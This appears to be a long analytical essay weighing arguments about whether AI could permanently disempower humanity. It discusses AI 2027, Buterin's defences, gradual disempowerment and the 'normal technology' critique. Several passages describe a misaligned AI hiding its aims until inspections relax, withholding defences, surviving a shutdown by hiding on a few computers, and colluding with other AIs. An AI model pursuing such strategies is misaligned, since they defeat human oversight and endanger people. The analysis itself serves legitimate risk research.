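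All of these dangers shrink once an AI holds decisive power, so waiting several decades makes most sense for an AI that has already won. Before that, waiting is risky, and people can affect how risky it is. If they inspect AI systems as carefully in the twentieth year without an incident as in the first, the danger to a hidden AI stays high and it has to act earlier, when it is less likely to succeed. Waiting becomes less risky for the AI if people relax because nothing has gone wrong.

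Most of what Yampolskiy describes therefore happens during the approach time. People could in principle stop the AI while it is still making itself indispensable, but they wouldn't know that they needed to. In his scenario they would have decades to do it, far longer than the 32 months in *AI 2027*.

### If the defenders have AI too

The strongest reply to these scenarios is that people's abilities would also grow during the delay. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued this in a July 2025 essay, which *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reproduces with comments from Kokotajlo and other researchers. Buterin expects AI to develop more slowly than it does in AI 2027, but he accepts the scenario's dates and most of its events for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences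 stay about where they were, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that a world that can do that should also be very hard to wipe out with a disease.

Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne infection to a quarter. Telling people at once that they are infected could cut it to a third of what remained, and a modest boost to the immune system could reduce it by another third. Together these would make transmission 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18 times lower. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, they would now infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. Buterin thinks a good chance of an attack partly failing might be enough to deter an AI that is already in a comfortable position and could lose it, though he doesn't claim that these measures would guarantee survival.

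Buterin sets conditions for keeping the defences out of the leading AI's control. Local authorities must run physical security with systems that the AI doesn't control, and the AI must be unable to hack all of those systems at once. He thinks this is achievable because software developers with superhuman bug-finders could fix flaws before releasing their code. People must also still want to defend themselves, so he suggests AI assistants that run on a person's own device and warn of manipulation. If few people adopted them, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and key engineers to do so.

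Kokotajlo agreed that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the story, and that more time would allow more defences. His main objection was that nobody in the race ending has a trustworthy AI to build those defences with, because OpenBrain and DeepCent have absorbed or crushed their competitors and both companies' AIs are misaligned. France, for example, might secure its power grid against hacking, but it would still have to defeat an army of robots made in the United States and China.

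Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, asked whether the AI systems could withhold defensive technology without giving themselves away. OpenBrain's staff could ask both the AI and human experts for their 50 best ideas for defence. If the AI had missed an excellent one, that would be evidence against it, and the company could retrain it. Kokotajlo replied that people rarely agree on what a suspicious omission means. He said that most people don't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, and that the company doesn't pursue the reforms outside experts would rank highest, but nobody treats this as proof of bad intent. Lukas Finnveden, also an AI researcher, thought pressure would work if everyone at OpenBrain shared the concern. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted their AI and only a few employees were worried.

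### Does a six-month lead matter?

Buterin's defence needs at least one capable AI on people's side, though it needn't be the most capable. Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose, because the misaligned AI might think of a strategy the aligned one hadn't, or sabotage its defences. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leading one, but he expects that making an AI safe would set a company back by more than that.

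Davidson replied that six months seems a small gap when a takeover needs physical infrastructure that takes years to build. Two figures from the scenario show why they disagree. In September 2027, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal 26 years of research, though the scenario forecasts that progress will run into limits. By contrast, a robot economy that doubles every year grows by only 41% in six months. A defender six months behind would therefore be quite competitive in industrial production, even with no hope of competing in research.

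Harm is delayed partly because the AI systems need factories, which supports Davidson's view. While Agent-5 waits for robots, a slightly weaker aligned AI would have time to install air filters, rewrite insecure software and warn governments. If such an AI existed in December 2027, people wouldn't yet have lost. Kokotajlo would answer that Agent-5 spends those months making sure no such AI exists.

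Finnveden also raised the possibility that, if every leading AI were misaligned, they might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains, which is roughly what happens in the scenario's 2029 deal. Davidson wondered why they would side with each other. Any one of them could report the rest for a reward, and people have courts and contracts that make their promises believable. AI systems planning to seize power by lying would have less reason to trust their partners, just as revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win.

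Finnveden supports offering deals to AI systems but doubts they would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if a credible offer of a large share of future resources would work, he thinks there is a less than 50% chance that people would make one. Once AI systems are capable enough, people would also be unable to judge which of them was telling the truth about the others. Davidson accepts that superintelligent systems would eventually be good at making deals while humans might not be. But he notes that an AI with modest wants might settle for far less, and that a few people could make the offer without waiting for all of humanity to agree.

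A sceptic could also doubt that whoever was able to build the defences would do so in time. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observed that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and that after Covid-19, governments did not invest massively in fast defences against the next pandemic. Both examples concern how people choose to use the time they have, and a longer delay doesn't change that by itself.

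### Plans that reach years ahead

Defenders might get trustworthy AI by using systems that don't plan far ahead. Barak and Edelman argued for this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, published in 2022, three years before the scenario. They distinguished AI with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing software, from AI with long-term goals, such as running a country for a generation or conquering the world. People can judge a bridge design on its merits, without having to carry it out first as they would with a thirty-year strategy.

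Barak and Edelman argue that for humans to lose control, a powerful AI with long-term goals would have to be much stronger than people assisted by AI with short-term goals. They compare two imagined companies, one run by a human with AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the second to have little or no advantage, because the world is too unpredictable for brilliant long-range plans to pay off. Similarly, a sophisticated weather model is far better than a rule of thumb at predicting tomorrow's weather, but hardly better at predicting the weather on a day several months away.

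They also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. If long-range decisions depended mainly on processing information, one might expect the company heads to score higher than the doctors. But everyone tested thinks at about the same speed, so the scores are weak evidence about a system that thinks fifty times faster.

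Some of Barak and Edelman's assumptions about AI are now out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful results, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. They thought long tasks would remain difficult because a system gets no useful reward if it reaches a dead end. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, it would finish 37% of 100-step tasks but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step ones. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train systems that write software and do research. By mid-2025, according to Buterin, the length of task that AI could complete alone was doubling about every seven months, a rate that would multiply it more than a hundredfold in four years. Tasks that take days are still far shorter than plans that take decades, but the difficulty of training hasn't confined AI to short tasks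 as Barak and Edelman expected.

They also doubted that intelligence helps much with manipulation, and gave the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone. But dogs don't ask their owners for advice. Buterin reports that many of the politicians, civil servants and programmers he meets already consult several AI systems when making decisions, which gives those systems a chance to influence them that the dog's owner lacks.

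The point about unpredictability has held up better, and it weakens Yampolskiy's argument. An AI that plans to strike in 2060 has to guess what rivals, governments and its own successors will be doing by then. The point has less force against *AI 2027*, where Agent-5, without any elaborate plan, gathers resources, wins trust and keeps its options open, all of which would be useful in almost any future.

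People would also need short-term helpers that don't come from Agent-5 or its offshoots, which supply most of the tools officials use by 2028 in the scenario. If people already had separate tools and most of the world's computers and factories, they might hold off a better planner, much as an amateur beat Stockfish with a large enough material advantage. They would have to build those tools during the approach time and keep Agent-5 from replacing them.

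### An exercise that the players lost

In a tabletop exercise, players make the decisions that a scenario's writers would otherwise make. One exercise based on *AI 2027*, held in Washington, included well-known AI experts and current or former government officials. An AI system in the game went rogue conspicuously, and one player said the warning was as clear as anyone could have hoped for. The players responded by shutting AI down internationally and unplugging the servers.

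They still lost, because the shutdown took a few months to complete, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most players agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find some way to rebuild its power.

The hidden AI had not yet harmed anyone in the game when the players judged that they had lost, much as a chess player resigns before checkmate. They might have been wrong, because an AI on a few computers has far less to work with than one that runs a company, and they had no equivalent of a chess tablebase to confirm that their position was lost. They had also switched off every other AI, including any that might have helped them find the hidden one. The player who described the game thinks rival AI systems could have made the result less certain, but worries that relying on them would hand over power in another way.

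The exercise shows that a clear warning and a willing government may not be enough if the response takes months. A faster shutdown might have caught the AI before it spread, and governments could prepare for one in advance. But the game is very weak evidence about how likely a loss is. Even if it had been a random sample of possible futures, one loss in one game would be compatible with a true loss rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. It wasn't a random sample, because whoever ran the game had to decide how capable the AI was and how easily it could hide. A collection of games with different assumptions would be more informative, and the alignment researcher who commented on the scenario has encouraged Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how his own exercises ended.

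## Slow loss of control through the economy and institutions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through a long series of small improvements in AI. Each step might look reasonable to whoever took it. This gradual disempowerment differs from the scenario in *AI 2027*, where an AI system hides that it wants power until it has enough, because it involves no such system and no decisive day.

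The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats slow loss of control as the baseline if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if developers learn to make AI systems do what their users want. In the post's scenario, people voluntarily give AI more and more power until AI systems control the future, and humanity probably doesn't survive long afterwards. This is a version of the checkmate argument in which people lose control by delegating it to AI rather than through a takeover.

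### Why institutions look after people

People have some explicit means of controlling institutions, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions also serve people because institutions can't run without them. A government that lets its workers starve collects less tax, and one that loses the loyalty of its soldiers may fall. A company has to offer wages that people will accept. Nobody designed this protection, and it lasts only while institutions need people.

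David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, gave a historical version of the argument in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He thinks competition spread liberal democracy, because countries whose people had schooling and a say in government could produce more and fight better. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Historians might give more weight to law, religion or moral conviction. The more those mattered, the less would be lost when workers are no longer needed. Governments already support pensioners, who mostly neither work nor fight, but pensioners vote and live in countries where most other adults work.

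AI could remove institutions' need for people. As it takes over physical and mental work, companies need fewer employees, and Duvenaud expects investors to stop paying for universities once machines bring a better return. The state needs fewer taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. In culture, AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and eventually they may exchange ideas mostly with one another, so that ideas spread without being useful to people. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already serve people imperfectly, and that AI could make this worse by pursuing an institution's existing aims more effectively. For example, a company that profits from keeping people awake and scrolling would get better at it.

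People can usually use one part of society to correct another. Voters make a polluting industry clean up, and journalists expose a corrupt minister. This gets harder if people gradually lose control of all the parts at once, because wealth influences laws and the news, and the news influences how people vote and what they buy.

Humanity also has no central authority and no agreed goals, as Chin and colleagues point out, and its direction emerges from billions of people and countless organisations reacting to each other. Many sensible local decisions to delegate can add up to a loss of control that nobody chose and nobody is responsible for noticing.

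### A state that stops living on wages

Suppose a democracy raises 60% of its revenue from wages in 2026 and 5% from AI firms. By 2045, AI does most of the work. Total revenue has tripled after inflation, with 10% coming from wages and 70% from AI firms. If revenue from each source falls in proportion to that source's activity, the state's exposure to workers and AI firms changes as follows.

| | 2026 | 2045 |
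|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost if a fifth of workers strike for a year | 12% | 2% |
| Revenue lost if AI firms move a fifth of their business abroad | 1% | 14% |
| Revenue lost if the government halves AI activity | 2.5% | 35% |

By 2045 the AI firms have the bargaining power that workers had in 2026. The finance ministry's priorities also change, even though no one there dislikes workers. In 2026, a training programme that raised all wages by 10% would have increased revenue by 6%, while a power station that raised AI firms' taxable profits by 10% would have increased it by 0.5%. In 2045, the programme would increase revenue by 1% and the power station would increase it by 7%.

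Voters notice that their jobs are disappearing, and politicians compete to promise protection. Duvenaud doubts that any party could deliver it, because he expects every government to face the same foreign competition and eventually give way to it. He doesn't expect one party to seize power and keep it.

If most people live on a universal basic income, they also have less reason to defend one another's freedom. Today, someone who earns a living doesn't usually make a neighbour poorer. But when the state divides a fixed sum among people who produce nothing, a group that wins a larger share leaves less for the others, and the government has to decide whose way of life deserves support. Duvenaud compares the recipients to baby birds cheeping for food, though he accepts that the comparison fails if people can get the total increased.

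Countries that depend on oil revenue are the nearest existing comparison. Many of them give their citizens little say in government, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. However, unlike the state in the example, Norway still needs most of its citizens to work.

### The comfortable years

Life in 2045 might be very good. Duvenaud expects most goods and services to become cheaper and better, and politicians with AI advisers to represent voters more effectively, at least in the short run. He thinks people could live in luxury apartments for a long time after losing most of their influence, while the machine economy grows around them.

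Duvenaud expects the danger to come later, when that economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. If machines used 2% of a limited resource and doubled their use every three years, they would use only 16% after nine years and 64% after fifteen. By the eighteenth year, they would need more than the entire supply. At that point, he says, an acre that supports a few people might look "criminally decadent" if it could support millions of virtual beings instead.

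In this version of the checkmate argument, harm comes long after people lose control, and they don't notice the loss because they are comfortable. It also needs different premises, since the takeover has no specific date and results from competition, whereas other versions attribute it to AI systems with bad aims. An AI system that faithfully carries out a profitable company's instructions could still help to displace people.

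### Where permanence is argued and where it is assumed

Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss as "effectively irreversible", mainly because the change that lets institutions drift also removes the means of correcting them. Strikes, boycotts and mutinies work because somebody needs the labour, the customers or the soldiers. The links between the economy, the state and culture make recovery harder, because a group that wants to repair one has to work through the other two. Duvenaud adds competition between states as another obstacle, since a government that left millions of unemployed citizens free to protest and campaign would face burdens that a more repressive rival avoided.

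These arguments explain why recovery would get harder, but they don't show that it would become impossible. People who lose their jobs keep their votes, so the citizens of the 2045 state could still elect a parliament that taxed AI firms at 90%. The loss of control would be permanent only if officials ignored such a law, firms escaped it, or voters stopped wanting it, indefinitely and in every country that mattered. Kulveit and colleagues do include voting among the controls that AI could weaken, but it is mostly an assumption that weakened elections would never work again.

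Ownership raises a similar difficulty. If AI systems do what they are told, their owners still give the orders, so a few people might become extremely powerful rather than humanity as a whole becoming powerless. Duvenaud answers that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings also went from absolute power to ceremonial roles. But the aristocrats and kings lost out to other people, and many of their descendants lived comfortably. Duvenaud acknowledges having no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't keep a small share of the wealth forever. He still puts the probability of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%, so his estimate relies heavily on how vulnerable people would be.

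If a few owners kept control, most people would have passed a point of no return, but humanity as a whole would not have. The owners could still change course, though nobody else could force them to.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to supply the missing steps. In its account, public outrage jumps from one issue to another and makes human deliberation look inefficient, which gives institutions a good reason to delegate more to AI. People who delegate lose the capacity to decide for themselves, so they cannot contest what the systems do. This makes the loss irreversible, even though people keep their voting rights throughout.

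The early links are plausible. The important step is the one from people being less able to contest decisions to being unable to contest them, and the paper asserts it without measuring anything. People who are out of practice are worse at challenging a decision, but they can practise again. In Park and colleagues' skill-loss model, skill returns, however slowly, whenever people stop delegating.

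### When the harm comes first

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a slow catastrophe with the opposite timing, called the accumulative hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. People suffer during the approach time, and there is hardly any harm delay after the trigger.

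Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids, small laboratories design pathogens with AI, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% hold more than 70% of the world's wealth. Society has survived all this so far.

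Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, and riots follow. People no longer believe official information, so governments struggle to restore order or work together. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail as conditions change, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No superintelligence is involved, and nobody intended the result.

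Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100. Each crisis lowers that capacity by 10, and the society regains 7 before the next one. After fifteen crises it can absorb only 55, so a shock of 60, which it could once have survived, would now destroy it. Kasirzadeh draws the decline as a zigzag for this reason, with local recoveries along a worsening trend. People living through it would have seen their society recover after each of the fifteen crises, and many would conclude that it was resilient.

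Even so, her account is much less favourable to the checkmate argument than Kulveit and colleagues'. In 2040 everybody knows before the threshold that something is wrong, but their society is losing its ability to act on the warnings. A government that its citizens trust could use a serious cyberattack to pass new security laws, but if they don't trust it, half of them might think it staged the attack.

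Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This explains why a collapse would spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. However, her scenario ends with recovery extremely hard rather than impossible, and with irreversible collapse a serious possibility.

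Her practical advice depends on the timing. For a sudden takeover by superintelligence, she recommends the kind of central control countries use for nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, she wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. If these bodies tracked only harms, they would be of little use during the comfortable years Duvenaud describes.

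### Too expensive to switch off

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. Most of the paper is about rivalry between states, but one part describes what they call the erosion of control, a loss that depends on neither hidden decline nor repeated crises.

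In this account, companies start by letting AI write emails and handle administration. Later it runs complex projects, then whole departments, then supply chains that no person could manage. Business speeds up, so companies need more AI to keep pace, and a firm that stops to check its systems falls behind. Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it. Meanwhile, people forget how to do the work themselves. Eventually they can't remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse, just as a modern country can't turn off its power grid without immense harm.

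Hendrycks and colleagues call this entanglement irreversible, but the reason they give is how much people would have to sacrifice to undo it. That makes it the kind of loss that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as extremely costly to reverse, unless nobody could survive the sacrifice. The difference matters because people might well accept a terrible sacrifice if they understood what they would otherwise lose.

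In the 2045 state, much depends on what people try to do. For every 100 in revenue the state had in 2026, it now has 300. Halving AI activity would leave it with 195, still nearly twice its 2026 revenue, and ending AI activity would leave 90. Both figures are optimistic, since other taxes would also fall and the state now has far more people to support. Even so, it might be able to afford a partial withdrawal spread over ten years, while an overnight shutdown would be a disaster.

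Entanglement also means that the harm comes from trying to take back control, whereas in the usual checkmate argument it follows a takeover whatever people do. People can postpone this harm by leaving the systems running, but each year of delay makes the eventual attempt more damaging. A government that cares about the next election has a good reason to leave the problem to its successor, which will have the same reason to delay.

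Preparation could reduce the disruption caused by switching AI systems off. A hospital that practises working without AI for one day a month can switch its systems off more easily than one that never does. Competition discourages this, since the practice costs money and a rival hospital can skip it.

### Would people let it happen?

Many people would presumably resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, centres his critique of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues on this point. He argues that their scenarios treat people as onlookers, with each change reinforcing the next and meeting very little resistance. He thinks this overstates technology's role in social change, and that a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely.

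Jedlička expects organised conflict instead. People whose incomes depend on AI might form a bloc to defend it, and people who had lost their jobs or their independence might form another to fight it. He thinks AI could provoke widespread reactance, psychologists' term for the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breaking textile workers of the 1810s. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on AI.

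Jedlička doubts that the process would end the same way everywhere. He thinks the European Union's welfare systems and labour laws might absorb the shock of lost jobs, while the Chinese Communist Party could restrict AI by direct order.

His term "social singularity" refers to upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI before the AI exists. If enough people believe that machines are about to make them powerless, they may prevent it, which would make the prediction false. In the terms of the checkmate argument, the backlash would come during the approach time, when it can do the most good.

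Jedlička's critique makes a smooth decline less likely, but he doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He allows that some paths could end in the disempowerment that the gradual scenarios describe, and that people could lose control permanently. A failed revolt might leave the people it was aimed at stronger for decades. He also warns that societies' past success in correcting themselves may be due to luck.

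Kasirzadeh's original text contains a partial answer to him. Her diagram includes recoveries, and she says that a society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as disruptions build up. In a footnote she lists as an open question how to tell when corrective forces are about to become too weak. She allows for resistance but has no model of when it would succeed.

According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt only in passing and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Duvenaud argued in his conversation with Wiblin that if 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of energy, governments would restrict today's forms of protest because they would collapse if they allowed them. In his view, governments now have to let people move about freely because they need people to get to work, and they would no longer have that reason. He also expects governments to deny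 citizens any AI capable of organising an effective protest, and to keep the best models for themselves.

Wiblin pointed out that people are supposed to lose political power even though they will have more time than ever, and better tools, to make trouble. Duvenaud replied that this is exactly why governments would crack down.

This mechanism partly answers Jedlička's objection, but it also makes the story less gradual. If a government bans protests because it fears collapse, its citizens can still bring it down, and everyone can see the ban. The 2045 state might then have something close to a decisive day, with an uncertain outcome.

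Duvenaud argues that competition would limit differences between countries, because states that kept their people in charge would fall behind. How much that matters depends on the consequences of falling behind. A state that richer rivals could conquer would have to copy them, but one that only grew more slowly could carry on as it was and preserve the knowledge of how to run a country without much AI. Chin and colleagues give another reason to value this variety: humanity has survived partly because its many parts tended not to fail in the same way at the same time. That protection would shrink if the same few AI models advised every government.

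Jedlička's objection is strongest against Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which people are frightened, poor and angry long before the trigger. It is weaker against the scenario with the luxury apartments, because reactance depends on people feeling that they are losing something, and people whose lives get better every year may not feel that.

### Little influence now, or none ever again

In October 2026, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki published *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis of extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. It traces how each outcome could happen and which barriers would have to fail. In this analysis, disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it.

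The Sienickis define two separate quantities. *H* is the influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. *Q* is the probability that people avoid losing their influence permanently, given that some hazardous process is under way. Neither has an agreed scale of measurement. The Sienickis distinguish them to stop anyone inferring one from the other.

Two countries in 2045 could both have an *H* of 0.2 but very different values of *Q*. In one, elected politicians still command the army, the tax office can collect money without help from the AI firms, and enough people know how to run the grid. Its *Q* might be 0.9. The other has none of these, and its *Q* might be 0.1. A survey of who makes the decisions would give the same result in both. Even a *Q* of 0.1 would not prove that the second country's loss was permanent, because it leaves some chance of recovery.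 A failure to recover by 2060 would not prove it either.

This standard is difficult for the gradual accounts to meet, because they describe how influence falls in much more detail than how the last means of restoring it disappears. Nobody could meet it with certainty, and anyone who waited for proof that recovery was impossible would be too late to act. For a decision in 2026, a large drop in *Q* is reason enough to act.

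The same paper shows why an estimate of AI risk shouldn't count only disasters. Total existential risk is

P(disaster) × (1 − probability of avoiding a permanent loss after it) + P(permanent loss without a disaster).

Suppose the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster is 10%, and people would avoid any permanent loss in 80% of such cases. Disasters would then contribute a 2% chance of permanent loss. If there is also a 5% chance of slow and permanent disempowerment with no disaster, the total is 7%, and an analyst who looked only at disasters would miss most of it. These percentages are invented, but an analyst can't assume the chance of slow disempowerment is zero just because it involves no disaster.

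### Is human influence falling?

Very little evidence bears on this directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI could decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have given up their authority. It notes that researchers still lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for armed forces alone. Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities include distinguishing helpful uses of AI from those that displace people, and finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is badly compromised. Until researchers find those thresholds, a measured decline in that influence wouldn't show how much time was left.

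The most relevant data come from individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines whether conversations with AI systems distort people's picture of reality or leave them with value judgements that aren't really their own. Taking an AI's advice doesn't by itself count as disempowerment in the study, since deferring to a good adviser can be sensible. In data from users' feedback, the potential for disempowerment rose over time, but the reasons are uncertain.

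That finding is about conversations, and a society could still regulate AI firms even if many of its citizens were badly advised. The study suggests one way that bad advice and loss of control might be connected. If teams of people and AI systems worked faster and more cheaply than people alone, they could come to dominate important parts of the economy and culture, even if their work departed from human values. The feedback data can't show whether this has begun.

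The 2045 example suggests that a better measure would track the share of public revenue that comes from wages, how much a long strike costs a government, and how long hospitals and power grids could run with their AI systems switched off. Duvenaud mentioned a project to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people are losing. To also test the claim that the loss is permanent, the index would have to record attempts to take decisions back from AI systems and how many succeeded.

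## The case that a slow process can be corrected, and what history says

People have brought many dangerous technologies under control, usually after they had done some damage. Steamboats, coal mines and early aircraft killed a lot of people before governments made them safer. The main objection to the checkmate argument starts from this record. It holds that an AI system can become powerful only if people build it, connect it to other systems and give it work to do. This takes years and many separate decisions, and the early mistakes will mostly be small ones that people can see and learn from. On this view, people can change course long before any AI is able to take over, so it hardly matters whether they could recover after losing control.

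### Checkpoints for intervention

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. They reconstructed it from books, articles and interviews because critics of AI risk had mostly made their case in the media rather than in academic journals. The reconstructed argument has three premises.

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
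2. The checkpoints include whether people build it, whether they give up control of the resources it needs, whether they automate the whole economy, whether they give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether they can still shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions along the way.

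The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three other researchers argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would at first need people to supply its energy, chips and data centres, so it would have reason to keep them alive, much as people have reason to keep the plants that produce their oxygen. Only a fully automated economy would end this dependence, and people could stop at many points before creating one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. He has since become more worried, and in 2025 he co-wrote the paper described in the previous section, which warns that AI could become too costly to switch off.

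Swoboda and colleagues think four of the five checkpoints come after a superintelligence exists, and reject all four. By definition, a superintelligence would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons without waiting for permission, and hide backups of itself in case someone tried to shut it down.

They see more promise in stopping before the system is built, but that works only if people can recognise a dangerous system before finishing it and agree not to finish it. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and tools for looking inside the models can produce convincing but wrong explanations. Companies also have money at stake. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, none of the leading AI developers joined, although OpenAI briefly paused some of its own training in 2026.

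This dismissal of the later checkpoints is too quick. People could automate most of the economy, or give AI systems control of weapons, while those systems were still well short of superintelligence. An army considering whether to hand a missile base to an AI in 2028 could refuse, and the AI might be unable to outwit the army. More of the checkpoints therefore fall within the approach time than Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge.

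The argument has a different weakness, which is that an opportunity to intervene is not the same as a successful intervention. Suppose there are five checkpoints and people have a 50% chance of stopping the danger at each. If the chances are independent, people will stop it somewhere with a probability of

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

But a single cause could defeat every checkpoint, such as a race between two countries or an AI that hides its aims from everyone who inspects it. If there is a 30% chance of such a cause, the probability of stopping the danger falls to 0.7 × 97%, or about 68%. Adding a hundred more checkpoints would not raise it above 70%.

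### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for a slow process in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades and remained under human control.

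"AI as Normal Technology" divides progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using the products, and eventually organisations and laws change to suit them. Rapid research speeds up only the start of this sequence. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on productivity, because factories had to change their layout, management and worker training before they gained much from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

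Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a medical software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied on the diagnosis it was meant to predict. Hospitals learn to be careful from failures like this. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new automatic halts to trading.

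Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they deny that capability automatically brings power. People can decide what a system has access to, audit it, monitor what it does and install devices that stop it when it crosses a limit. They reject the checkmate argument's takeover premise, so they don't need to discuss whether a takeover would be permanent.

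For harms that happen anyway, they recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Governments would strengthen defences across society instead of trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading. Examples include screening orders for biological materials, fixing vulnerable software, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report accidents.

The essay leaves out two subjects that bear on takeover. It excludes military AI, where competition is fiercest and the machines can use force, and it doesn't predict what will follow the advanced but controllable AI it describes. Narayanan and Kapoor add that safety regulation could fail if companies adopted AI too fast for regulators to step in in time, though they had seen no sign of such rapid adoption in high-stakes work.

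In a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that the long path from a new capability to its effects gives people "many points of leverage". They expected this to hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because much of what limits an AI's power lies outside the system. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it.

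The evidence on that condition is changing. An August 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, included in *At a glance*, a list of their essays, concluded from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. But if *AI 2027* is right that a company could replace its whole research staff with AI in 2027, Narayanan's exception may apply soon.

Kapoor and Narayanan made a more important concession in a May 2026 essay in *AI as Normal Technology*. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted that AI would change the job market slowly, but not that its dangers were manageable. They replied that they had never based both conclusions on the same argument. Slow adoption is the reason to expect slow change in the job market, but the danger from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

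An AI that escaped and copied itself onto stolen computers would likewise be in the position of an attacker, and hospitals and banks being slow to adopt AI would not hold it back. An AI that gained power by being useful, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, would have to wait for people to give it more responsibility. Slow adoption therefore protects people much better against the second route to takeover than against the first.

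### Whether the warning comes in time

The two sides often answer claims the other has not made. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform society, which is a claim about approach time. Aguirre argues that people who have lost control to a superintelligence won't get it back, which is a claim about the harm delay. Both could be right, since people might have plenty of time before losing control but no way to regain it afterwards.

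Their real disagreement is over whether serious problems will become visible before the point of no return. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will, because an AI must do well in unimportant roles before anyone trusts it with important ones. In their example, a robot is sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it ran a factory.

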